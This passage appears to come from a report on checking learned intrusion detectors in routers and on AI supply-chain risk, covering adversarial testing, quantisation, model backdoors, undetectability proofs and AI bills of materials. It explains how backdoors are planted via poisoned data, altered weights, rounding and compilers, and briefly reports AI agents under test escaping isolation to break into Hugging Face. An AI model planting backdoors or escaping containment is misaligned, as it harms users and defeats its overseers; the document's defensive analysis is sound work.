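A test household could therefore send the brand 1,024 counts instead of a recording of its traffic. If the brand knew that no attack had taken place, it could calculate the false-positive rate from the counts alone. It could also test a revised list on old counts without returning to the home.

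Many of the inputs should never occur. TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, always uses port numbers. UDP, a simpler protocol, has ports but no connection flags, and ICMP, which carries error messages and pings, has neither. If the "other" protocols also have neither, ordinary packets can produce only 144 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 155 of the 1,024 inputs. The model's outputs for the remaining 869 matter only if a fault or a deliberate attack produces those inputs.

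Such impossible inputs appear to be present in the training data. Attacks make up about half of Hakim and colleagues' sample of Edge-IIoTset, and 40.5% of the attack records have no destination port, so these are about 20% of all records. But 88.4% of the training records are TCP, so at most 11.6% could correctly lack a port. Roughly one record in eleven seems to be TCP traffic without a destination port. The most likely cause is missing values in the dataset, so the decision tree's main shortcut may partly be a recording error.

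### Nobody can write down the right answers

The list can't show which of the 1,024 answers are correct, because the same input can come from an attack or from harmless traffic. A phone that opens a web page sends a TCP connection request from a high-numbered port to a well-known one. An attacker who scans for open ports or floods a server with requests does the same, so the classifier receives the same input in both cases.

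Suppose this input makes up 30% of attack flows and 5% of harmless flows. In a training set with equal numbers of both, 86% of the flows with this input are attacks, so "attack" is the better answer. In a home where one flow in 10,000 is an attack, only 0.06% of the flows with this input are attacks. Flagging the input adds five percentage points to the false-positive rate, and ignoring it misses 30% of attacks. Whatever is proved about the model, no single entry in the list for this input is right for both the laboratory and the home.

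Richer inputs would separate some of these cases, but "attack" would still depend on things outside the traffic, such as whether the owner authorised a scan. Narrower tasks are easier to specify. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) describes a system that generates rules for detecting attacks on known software flaws. A checker finds examples that a proposed rule gets wrong, and the system uses them to improve the rule. The rules caught attacks on 81.5% of 281 known vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms on 281 harmless IoT communications.

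There were no false alarms in 281 trials, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, which is no better than the router's original rate. The tests also used attacks that the system had already observed, so they don't show whether the rules would catch a variant. Still, each rule has a definite target, and an engineer can read the rule and disagree with it.

For learned detectors, partial requirements are more realistic than a complete definition of an attack. The aircraft-parts problems in VNN-COMP include monotonicity, meaning that when certain inputs move in one direction, the output must not move the wrong way. Similarly, a flood detector could be required to keep an existing alarm on if the number of packets per second rises and nothing else changes, without specifying when alarms should start.

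Proofs about camera detectors need to cover realistic changes, such as rain or a different angle, which limits on how much each pixel can change don't describe. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a generative model, a network trained to produce such changes, as part of the requirement. The proof then covers everything the generative model can produce within set limits, so it may not hold for real rain if the model's rain is unrealistic.

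### Trying to fool the detector

Adversarial tests look for altered inputs that the model gets wrong. Hakim and colleagues ran one on 100 records per model. Accuracy started at 94% to 95% and fell by 44 to 45 percentage points for the decision tree and the convolutional network, and by 88 points for the feed-forward and recurrent networks. Resistance to altered inputs did not predict how well a model transferred to other datasets. The decision tree, one of the two more resistant models, had the lowest F1 of the four on Gotham but the highest on WUSTL-IIoT.

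These figures are hard to apply to real traffic. The paper describes no rule that kept the altered records valid, so the search could have set a connection flag to 0.3, although a real flag is either on or off. The paper also reports no limit on the size of the changes. A large enough change can fool any model that labels some records as attacks and others as normal, so the tree may have done better only because the search failed more often. About half of the records were attacks, so a drop of 0.44 would fit a search that succeeded with only one of the two classes.

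For a detector with 1,024 inputs, the list gives a better answer. Attackers can usually choose their source port, but the destination port depends on the service they want to reach. The brand can look up whether a different source-port category would remove an alarm, and the result applies to packets that an attacker could send. Chehade and colleagues' test with padded packets was realistic in the same way.

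A model's resistance to altered versions of known attacks is also weak evidence that it will detect new types of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* compared the two with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. A random forest's worst-case detection rate on known attacks with limited changes was 24 percentage points higher than its average rate on attack types missing from training. The gap was 60 points for XGBoost, 65 for a convolutional network and 72 for a transformer.

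Quantisation can make an adversarial test misleading. Huckelberry and colleagues compared attacks on 8-bit and full-precision versions of two MLPerf Tiny models. They built an imitation of each model from its outputs for 50,000 images, then used the imitation to find images that might fool the original. The table shows the results for the ten-class image classifier. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier study by Costa and Pinto.

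| Method | Information used | Accuracy lost, 8-bit (points) | Accuracy lost, full precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | scores | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square, small changes | scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Square, larger changes | scores | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| Boundary | decisions only | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA | decisions only | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Imitation model | decisions only | 47.3 | 44.6 |

The score-based methods alone would mislead a tester into concluding that quantisation makes the model much more robust. These methods search by following small changes in the score, but an 8-bit score moves in steps, so a slight change to the image often leaves the score unchanged. The imitation is not quantised, so it doesn't have this problem.

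In the table, Huckelberry and colleagues' method and the other two decision-only methods each did about equally well on the quantised and unquantised versions of the model. This doesn't support their conclusion that the method exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. A simpler reading is that quantisation left the model about as easy to fool as before and made score-based tests unreliable. The comparison is rough, because the methods allowed changes of different sizes.

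On the doorbell task of recognising people, the 8-bit model lost at most 12.7 points to the imitation. It lost none to Boundary or GeoDA, but 26.4 to a score-based method that made much larger changes. A vendor could therefore describe the model as perfectly robust by reporting only the Boundary result.

None of this shows that someone could walk past a real doorbell unnoticed. The researchers sent digital images straight to the chip in place of the camera's signal. Their changes were at most eight brightness levels out of 255, and a lens, changing light and image noise could easily wipe out such a faint pattern. The researchers suggest that printed clothing or stickers could work, but didn't test any.

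### Monitoring the detector in use

A run-time monitor is a program that checks the detector while it runs. The router could store one bit for each of the detector's 1,024 possible inputs (128 bytes) to mark which ones appeared in the vendor's tests. If a flow produced an unmarked input, the app could report "not tested" instead of "harmless".

A monitor can also watch the alarm rate. The router should raise about ten alarms a day if it handles 1,000 flows. The decision tree that Hakim and colleagues moved to the Gotham network flagged 56% of harmless records, which would mean 560 alarms a day. A difference that large would show that something was wrong, even without labelled data.

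Missed attacks are much harder to notice, because a detector that misses every attack raises no alerts, just like a working detector in a home that nobody is attacking. The router could regularly run a few stored attack examples through the model. This would reveal a damaged file or a bad update, but not whether the model would miss a new kind of attack.

Monitors raise false alarms too, including the one that Azizi and colleagues built. The manufacturer also has to decide what happens after a warning. If the router switches off the detector whenever the traffic looks unusual, an attacker can disable it by sending unusual traffic.

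### What each method needs from the supplier

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every input in a stated set meets a written requirement | The final file with its weights, and an exact description of the chip's arithmetic |
| Complete list | Every decision, if there are few possible inputs | A device that accepts chosen inputs, and the definition of each input |
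| Statistical test | Error rates, within a margin, for conditions like those in the sample | A finished device, labelled data, and enough detail about the training data to avoid overlap |
| Adversarial test | Particular changes fool the model, though finding none proves little | A device that accepts many inputs and returns decisions; weights allow a stronger search |
| Run-time monitor | Inputs or alarm rates have moved away from those in the tests | A summary of the test data, and firmware that can read the model's inputs and outputs |

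The retail brand can run the statistical test on routers bought in a shop, using the sample sizes worked out earlier for false alarms. It can also run some adversarial tests on them by sending altered packets and watching the app. Most of the other work needs the vendor's cooperation, or at least a way to feed chosen inputs to the model.

Vendors may not want to share their weights with a customer. An independent laboratory could examine the model under a confidentiality agreement and give the brand the result and a checksum of the file. The brand would then have to read the file from its own router and compare its checksum with the laboratory's, which is possible only if the manufacturer hasn't locked the chip's memory.

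## How do unknown suppliers add to the risk?

If the laboratory's checksum matches, the retail brand knows that its router contains the file the laboratory examined. It still doesn't know who trained the model, on what data, or which other products use it. Only companies further up the supply chain have that information, and any of them could have introduced a fault, by accident or on purpose.

### What each company can see

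Suppose the chip vendor built its classifier by downloading a small traffic model from Hugging Face, a public hub for models, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on the public dataset. The table shows what each party would usually have, given how the companies divide the work. A contract could change this.

| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's publisher | The recordings and the labelling method | A list of the models trained on them |
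| Base model's publisher | The first weights and the training code | A list of the products built on the model |
| Chip vendor | The base model, the fine-tuned model, the conversion settings and the test results | The base model's training data, and traffic from customers' homes |
| Conversion tool's maker | The tool's source code | The models that its users convert |
| Contract manufacturer | The converted model and the finished firmware | The original model and its training data |
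| Retail brand | The router, the leaflet and customers' complaints | Nearly everything above |

A labelling error can go unnoticed even when it causes false alarms, because the brand that hears about the alarms can't examine the training, and the dataset's publisher, who could recognise the error, never hears about the alarms.

Converting a model to run on a device also hides information about it. *TensorFlow Lite* files are read-only, and nobody can turn one back into the original model, according to *THEMIS* (2025). For microcontrollers, a related tool turns the model into C++ source code (*EdgeMark*, 2025). The manufacturer compiles this code with the rest of the firmware, so there may be no separate model file to find.

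Determined outsiders can still learn a good deal about the models in a device. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected models from the firmware of Apple's phones, tablets, computers and TV boxes, and rebuilt 155 compiled ones into a form they could load and run. They recovered weights and network structures, but no training data.

### How many products share a model?

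Nobody seems to have published a census of the machine-learning models inside cameras, routers and industrial controllers. The closest available evidence covers software libraries, phone apps and Apple's products.

*AutoFirm* (2024) examined the libraries in 6,901 firmware images from connected devices. Manufacturers rarely replaced outdated or vulnerable versions, and the flaws stayed in the firmware for years. A model supplied in the same kind of vendor kit may well stay in the firmware just as long.

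Phone apps often contain the same models. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) extracted 3,845 models from popular apps and found that only 800 were distinct. Two companies' kits accounted for about three quarters of the models in proprietary formats. Some of the duplicates may come from one app appearing in several stores. Other models are near-copies. In *Smart at what cost?* (2021), 4.2% of the models differed from another model in at most three layers, which suggests that developers had fine-tuned ready-made models.

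At Apple, Agyemang and colleagues found that 84 of the 100 compiled models in the TV software had a counterpart elsewhere with identical bytes or identical metadata. They also inserted invisible characters into messages to fool a text-message filter. The altered messages produced identical outputs on all three copies of the filter that they tested.

Sharing a model isn't always worse than using separate ones. Suppose twenty brands each sell 100,000 routers, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. With twenty unrelated models, there is a 64% chance that at least one brand has a flawed model, but almost no chance that all twenty do. With one shared model, the chance of a flaw is only 5%, but it would affect all two million routers. The expected number of flawed routers is 100,000 either way. A shared model may also get more testing, and it needs only one fix, but the brands have to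 know that they share it.

Public hubs are a poor source of information about where a model came from. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face and notes that the field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified. It cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish and reuse models. Of the publishers, 60% verified a base model using the platform's own tags and descriptions, which is a weak check if nobody has verified the tags.

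### Model files that run code

Many models on Hugging Face come in files that use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded, so a malicious file can take over an engineer's computer before anyone uses the model. The pickle file doesn't end up on the router, because conversion produces a new file, but the engineer's computer may hold firmware, other models and the keys the vendor uses to sign updates.

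In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for unsafe files, backdoors or dangerous operations. References to 3,757 of them (22%) appeared in the public code of 5,040 GitHub projects. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones. One flagged text classifier had 24 descendants, and only four of them had moved to safetensors, a format that stores numbers and no code.

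These figures measure exposure rather than attacks. The flagged model that appeared most often in code is a test file from Hugging Face, so a flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. A model's name in a program also doesn't show that anyone ran the program.

Nguyen and colleagues also searched 1,156 Python files for common ways of using the flagged models. None of the patterns they found included checking where the model came from, and some programs switched on an option that lets a downloaded model run its own code. The search would have missed rare checks, or checks that companies run elsewhere in their build process. Scanners for dangerous pickle files exist, but the paper cites earlier work in which they failed to detect well-hidden code.

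### Backdoors in data and weights

A model stored in a safe file format can still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Research on backdoors grew rapidly after the 2017 paper BadNets, in which researchers added a small pixel pattern to some training images and gave those images a wrong label. The trained model gave that label whenever the pattern appeared and otherwise worked normally.

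Someone who poisons training data in this way doesn't need access to the vendor. A contributor to a public dataset could do it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* that an attacker could also tamper with the sensors that collect the data. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the poisoning. If the trigger occurs naturally in one flow in a million, a test with 10,000 flows has about a 1% chance of including it.

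A supplier who has the finished model can change its weights directly. Agyemang and colleagues did this on a virtual iPhone with Apple's protections disabled, changing 16 bytes in the weights of a model that predicts a user's interactions. The change reversed the model's decision on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the other. They saw no sign that the system checked the file while running. An ordinary iPhone would block the change because it keeps system files read-only and verifies them at start-up, but cheap connected devices may not have such protection.

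Backdoor scanners have performed poorly on models converted to lower precision. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted BadNets-style backdoors in image classifiers and tested five defences on two datasets. The overall detection rate was 20% at full precision and zero after conversion to 8 bits, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

The test may have been unfair to some of the defences. Three of the five look for poisoned or triggered samples in the data, but the published protocol supplied only clean data, so they had nothing to find. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that pushes every image into one class. It adjusts the pattern in tiny steps, and on an 8-bit model it may fail for the same reason as the score-based attacks in Huckelberry and colleagues' tests. The drop to zero is therefore a good reason to test scanners on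 converted files, but not a reliable estimate of how often they fail.

Detection at full precision can also be little better than guessing. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on a new backdoor in nine combinations of network and image dataset. The scanners' average advantage, which is roughly recall minus the false-positive rate, was 0.12. A scanner with that advantage might, for example, flag 20% of backdoored models and 8% of clean ones. At those rates, if one model in 1,000 on a hub had such a backdoor, only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

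### Backdoors that appear during conversion

Some backdoors work only after someone quantises the model, which means reducing its numerical precision. Hong and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with a model that behaved normally at full precision and responded to a trigger only after quantisation. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment. The full-precision model was about as accurate as an ordinary backdoored model used for comparison (83%) and became vulnerable only when the researchers reduced its precision. At 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Later attacks work more reliably across different quantisation methods, according to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), which also proposes a way to remove the backdoors.

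Someone needs to examine both the original model and the converted file. The router's vendor will miss this kind of backdoor if it scans only the original, and the brand's scanner may fail on the converted file, as the scanners in Pandey and Ye's tests did.

Whoever quantises a model can also plant a backdoor in it, even if they had no part in training it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* by choosing which way to round certain weights. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.3172 was rounded to 0.315. Rounding it the other way gives 0.320, which is almost as close. Some legitimate tools also round weights to the farther value to preserve accuracy, so unusual rounding isn't proof of tampering.

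Even an unmodified compiler can activate a hidden backdoor. Compilers reorder calculations to make them faster, which changes floating-point results by a millionth or less. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models that amplify these differences when the input contains a trigger. Across six models and three unmodified compilers, the trigger always worked after compilation, while four scanners detected no backdoor before it. Compilation did not change the models' decisions on clean inputs, so comparing the original and final versions on ordinary inputs, as Shin recommends for finding conversion errors, would not have exposed the backdoor.

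They also examined 100 popular Hugging Face models and found inputs for 31 of them on which compilation changed the decision. They searched for inputs whose two highest scores were almost tied, so these cases resemble Rane's close calls more than planted backdoors. The main experiments used a server processor and a graphics card. The attack may not work on a microcontroller, because its integer sums don't depend on the order of the additions, although differences in rounding and clipping could make an attack possible in another way.

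### What the undetectability theorem proves

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient algorithm can detect certain backdoors if some standard problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe.

They compare two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier h. The malicious one produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, with which the attacker can change any input x into a nearby input x′ such that

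h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. The practical meaning of this definition depends on the tester's access.

A tester with query access can run the model on chosen inputs but can't look inside it. An attacker can hide a backdoor in any model from such a tester by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of the secret key can create. Inputs with a valid signature get the attacker's answer, and all others get the normal one. To find an input where the backdoored model differs from the original, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who sees signed inputs still can't make new ones. But a tester who can read the model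 might find the signature check, since the paper's method doesn't hide it.

With full access, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The theorem covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are random numbers, and training sets only the output weights. The attacker follows the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph. These backdoors are easy to copy because the attacker adds the same key to every input. Anyone who obtains both an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other and reuse the key.

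Most detectors in use are not built this way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether backdoors in models in general can be undetectable to a tester with full access. Choudhary and colleagues extended that work to pre-trained image classifiers by hiding the backdoor in random noise added to the weights. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had similar noise added, so it gives the attacker no guarantee against a tester who has the original weights and can see that they were changed. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer with a reference score might notice.

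Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for some deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the backdoored version from the honest one. The result requires a first layer made of random numbers that training doesn't change, and this layer must output far fewer values than it receives. Someone with the key can make two different inputs produce almost the same output. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations at least as powerful as the attacker's.

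The brand could check the hypothetical router's classifier despite the theorem, because it has only 1,024 possible inputs. That is too few for an input to carry a secure signature, and a complete list would show every decision, including any that a supplier had planted. The brand might still mistake a planted answer for an ordinary error, but it could reduce the danger by having the firmware reject the 869 inputs that no valid packet should produce. It couldn't check a camera detector this way, because there are too many possible images to list.

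It may be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on some secret inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. The attacker can't predict these inputs, and repeating the process with new random numbers makes an error unlikely. For models, the proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that the distinction between attacks and harmless activity follows such a pattern.

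Training a new model would be simpler when the model is only five kilobytes. This takes little computing power and removes anything hidden in the old weights, but the new model is only as trustworthy as its training data. Training the old model further is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any neural network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged. However, a model that never changes during training would look suspicious.

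The risk also depends on which supplier is dishonest. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. The model then learns the trigger rule from labelled examples, and a defender with full access to the model and as many examples can reconstruct the rule by the same method. An attacker limited to labels therefore can't plant a rule that is easy to install but impossible for the defender to learn. This limit doesn't apply to the chip vendor, which controls the weights and the random numbers. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting the backdoor, and a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any examples of the trigger.

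### What has happened outside laboratories

In the backdoor experiments described here, the researchers made the backdoors themselves. There seems to be no public case of a supplier hiding one in a commercial device's learned detector. Liu and colleagues cite Tay as a well-known example of real-world poisoning. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive language from its users and went offline within 16 hours.

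Attackers have tampered with ordinary software in the device supply chain. In June 2025, the FBI warned about BADBOX 2.0, a network of millions of infected devices such as cheap Android TV boxes. Criminals infected some of them before sale and others through malicious apps during set-up. The known harm came from malware, not altered models, but anyone who can add malware to a router's firmware can also replace a five-kilobyte classifier in it.

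Model hubs are also targets. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *ИИ-агент атаковал Hugging Face* that the agent got in through a malicious dataset and that the company revoked the compromised keys. Antipov (2026), in *Так вот, кто стоял за взломом Hugging Face*, traced the attack to OpenAI models under test that should have stayed in an isolated environment. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways the agent got in and says it then moved between internal systems.

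None of this shows that the agent altered a hosted model. A vendor that recorded its base model's checksum before July could compare it with the file on the hub today, while other vendors would have to rely on the hub's investigation.

The lack of known backdoors in detectors is only weak evidence that none exist, because few people examine the models in cheap devices and owners rarely notice missed attacks.

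### Do the gaps make each other worse?

A common argument for supply-chain records is that missing information compounds. It rests on three claims, each partly right: without the training data, no one can judge whether a detector will work elsewhere; without the conversion record, no one can repeat the tests; and without the model's lineage, no one can find the other products that share a fault.

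The brand can measure false alarms in 59 homes without knowing how the detector was trained. Measuring recall is harder, because detectors tend to miss more attacks of types that were absent from their training data. If the brand tests with the same attacks as the public dataset, it will overestimate recall for other attacks. It would need at least a list of the datasets and attack types used in training.

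Without a conversion record, the brand can still repeat tests on the finished router, but it can't apply the vendor's results for the original model to the router or find out why the two differ. An independent laboratory could try to rebuild the router's file from the original model and compare the rebuilt file with the router's, which might expose deliberate changes in rounding. It would need the conversion tool's version, the settings and the calibration data. Without the same calibration data, an innocent difference could look like tampering.

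The case for lineage is the strongest. Someone who has the firmware of every product, as Apple does, can easily find identical copies by checksum. But checksums fail after small changes. Agyemang and colleagues found three models whose weights were identical on the TV box and other devices, but whose complete files differed because of an internal build label. Names are also unreliable, since another file with a familiar name turned out to be a different model. A fine-tuned or newly quantised copy would be even harder to match. *modelDNA* estimates relationships from samples of the weights, but it can return no verdict because its designers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

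Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, want component records partly so that companies can respond quickly to newly discovered flaws. Suppose a researcher reports that the router ignores one kind of password-guessing attack. If the cause is a labelling error in the public dataset, every model trained on it may have the same fault. If the fault came from the base model, it may affect all the models derived from it. If it arose during quantisation, it may affect only products with the same converted file. Different companies need to be warned in each case, and the brand can't tell which ones without the data, the conversion record and the lineage. It can replace the model in its own router, but other brands that use the vendor's kit will learn of the fault only if the vendor passes on the warning.

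## What should a bill of materials record about a model?

If an ordinary software library in the router had a known flaw, the retail brand could search for the library and find every product that contains it within minutes. The same kind of search would probably miss a flaw in the traffic classifier, although the classifier is also a firmware component.

### How the search works for ordinary software

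Suppose the firmware contains version 2.3.1 of ExampleTLS, an invented library for encrypted connections. Its SBOM entry gives the name, producer, version and an identifier, such as the Package-URL `pkg:generic/exampletls@2.3.1`, a standard address that combines the package's type, name and version. The entry also has a hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. Dependency links show that the firmware includes a web server, which in turn includes ExampleTLS.

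A researcher then reports that every version before 2.4.0 accepts forged certificates, and a public vulnerability database publishes the identifier with that range of versions. The brand's software searches all its SBOMs for the identifier, finds version 2.3.1 and follows the dependency links up to the finished products. The brand's engineers need these links because they may not know that the web server includes the library. The hash shows whether the file is the published 2.3.1 or an altered copy.

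Some matches are harmless, for example if the web server never calls the faulty function. A supplier can explain this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, which states whether a known flaw affects a particular product. If the SBOM is complete, the brand can also conclude from a search that finds nothing that it doesn't have the faulty library.

Suppose a researcher reports that a classifier misses slow password guessing. If the flaw were in a software library, a range of version numbers could identify the affected copies, because the flaw would stay in particular lines of code until someone changed them. A model's faults lie in its weights and data, and retraining can change all the weights at once, so the fault may disappear in one version and return in the next. A search by name or hash also misses other models that share the fault through a common dataset or base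 model.

Even an unchanged model can be acceptable for one customer and useless for another, because its precision depends on how rare attacks are on each network, which a version number doesn't record.

Some databases flag unsafe models on public hubs, but a search by identifier finds only the flagged models. It would miss the 419 fine-tuned descendants that Nguyen and colleagues traced. The ordinary search works as well for the runtime that executes the model as for any other library.

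### The general minimum elements of July 2026

The current baseline for ordinary SBOMs is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this non-binding guidance with 17 partner agencies to replace a US list from 2021.

The baseline has 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and the algorithm that produced the hash. The other nine describe the SBOM, including its author, the author's digital signature, the time of the last change and the tool that generated it.

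The rules for filling in these fields are stricter than in 2021. An SBOM should now cover all components, including the dependencies of dependencies, while the old rule covered only the top level. Every release should have its own SBOM. If a value is missing, the author should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. That would help the router brand, which can negotiate for access to training data the vendor marks as withheld but has to ask someone further up the supply chain if the vendor marks it as unknown.

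A manufacturer could follow all these rules and still leave the model out. An SBOM may exclude non-code files, and a model file consists mostly of numbers. The hash field refers to an "executable component artifact", which poorly describes a file of weights. A dependency is a component that another component needs to operate, and the router's classifier runs without the base model or the public dataset.

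CISA accepts that AI systems may need more fields, but it adds none and refers readers to a list that the G7 countries published two months earlier.

### The G7 list, cluster by cluster

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It lists 50 elements, in seven clusters, that supplement the general SBOM elements. The publishers include the cybersecurity agencies of the US (CISA), Germany (BSI) and France (ANSSI). The list is voluntary, and ANSSI expects it to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

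The metadata cluster describes the record itself. The brand can use the author's name to find out whom to ask about an entry, and the signature to check whether anyone has changed the record since the author signed it. The version and timestamp identify the latest copy. The brand's software uses the name and version of the data format to read the file, while the name and version of the generating tool help if that tool turns out to overlook components. The "generation context" records whether the author made the record before, during or after the build. A record from before the build could miss changes that the contract manufacturer made later. The last element, the dependency relationship, can show that one component includes another or is "largely derived from" it.

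The system-level cluster covers the whole product. Its name, producer, version and timestamp let the brand match the record to a release of the router, and the list of components shows how many models and databases the system contains. The brand can learn from the data flow whether the router sends traffic records to a cloud service, and from the data usage whether the vendor uses them to improve its models. The input and output properties include preprocessing, which matters if the gateway and the training software count flows differently. The intended application area would show whether the vendor built the classifier for, say, a factory.

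The models cluster has the most elements. The name, identifier, version, timestamp and producer let the brand look up a model and contact its maker. The general SBOM rules allow one producer per component, but the G7 list allows several, so a record can name both the company that first trained the model and the one that fine-tuned it. The hash and its algorithm let the brand check that a file matches the one recorded. A description covers the model's abilities, known limitations and lineage. Other elements give the architecture, size, inputs and outputs, training method, licence and links to further documents. An engineer can use them to judge whether the model fits the chip and whether a verification tool can handle it.

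The datasets cluster covers data from the model's whole life cycle. A name, identifier and hash would distinguish the original release of a dataset from a corrected one, and the choice of release made a large difference in Campos's tests. The description gives a dataset's purpose, such as training or evaluation, so the brand can check whether the vendor tested the model on its training data. The content element covers the subject and format. The provenance includes who collected and labelled the data and how, so the brand can tell whether the traffic came from a laboratory or from homes. Statistical properties, such as the mean and range, allow a rough comparison with a customer's traffic. The remaining elements cover any sensitive data, the licence, the software behind the dataset and any earlier dataset it derives from.

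The infrastructure cluster has only two elements. One lists the software needed to deliver and run the system, including firmware and runtimes, so the brand can check it for known flaws. The other links to a hardware bill of materials, a separate list of physical parts.

The security cluster describes protective measures and any certificates the producer has obtained, which a buyer can compare with its own requirements. It also links to the producer's security contact file and a database of known vulnerabilities, so the brand knows where to report the password-guessing fault and where to look for a response.

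The last cluster covers performance. It includes security metrics, such as robustness against manipulation, and operational indicators, such as uptime, incident resolution time, latency and the number of requests handled. The operational indicators would help a buyer of a cloud service more than a buyer of a router that raises false alarms.

### The same facts in CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list describes what to record but does not specify a file format. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. In December 2025, version 1.7 became the second edition of an international standard, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). SPDX is a Linux Foundation project. Its version 3.0.1 covers AI models and datasets (SPDX, 2024), and the project released a draft of version 3.1 in January 2026 for testing only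 (SPDX, 2026). BSI's technical guideline on SBOMs accepts both formats, and BSI raised the minimum versions to CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 (BSI, 2025).

| Fact | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An "AIPackage", which is a kind of software package |
| Its parent model | "Ancestors" in the component's pedigree | A relationship between two packages |
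| Datasets | Separate data components, or short entries in the model card | A dataset profile with size, collection method and preparation |
| Conversion | Pedigree, plus a workflow with tools, inputs and outputs | A build profile with the build's type, parameters and environment |
| Test results | Type, value, slice and confidence interval | A metric and its decision threshold |
| Known limitations | A list | One text field |

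CycloneDX gives more explicit guidance on lineage and conversion. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, treats fine-tuning, quantisation and changes of file format as steps that belong in the pedigree. Each quantised file can be a component with its own identifier. The relevant part of the router's record could look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

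```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "flow-classifier-int8",
  "version": "1.1",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..."}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "flow-classifier-float32",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b204..."}]
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "quantitativeAnalysis": {
      "performanceMetrics": [{
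        "type": "false-positive rate",
        "value": "0.01",
        "slice": "public testbed, harmless flows"
      }]
    }
  },
  "properties": [
    {"name": "examplevendor:threshold", "value": "0.85"}
  ]
}
```

A program can search thousands of such records for the hash b204 and find every product with a converted copy of that model. The threshold is harder to search for. MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Component::PerformanceMetric*, the documentation for a CycloneDX programming library, lists only the four properties in the table for a test result. The vendor therefore has to put the threshold in a property it names itself, which another company's software won't recognise.

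The SPDX field *metricDecisionThreshold* records the threshold used to compute a metric such as precision or recall. The vendor could record conversion settings in SPDX's build profile, which is designed for software builds in general and holds a build's parameters and a checksum of its configuration file.

Both formats leave nearly all of this optional. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* allows a record to omit the type of model and its limitations, while the first conformance rule in SPDX's *AI* profile requires licence information. A record that includes the licence can therefore be valid without error rates.

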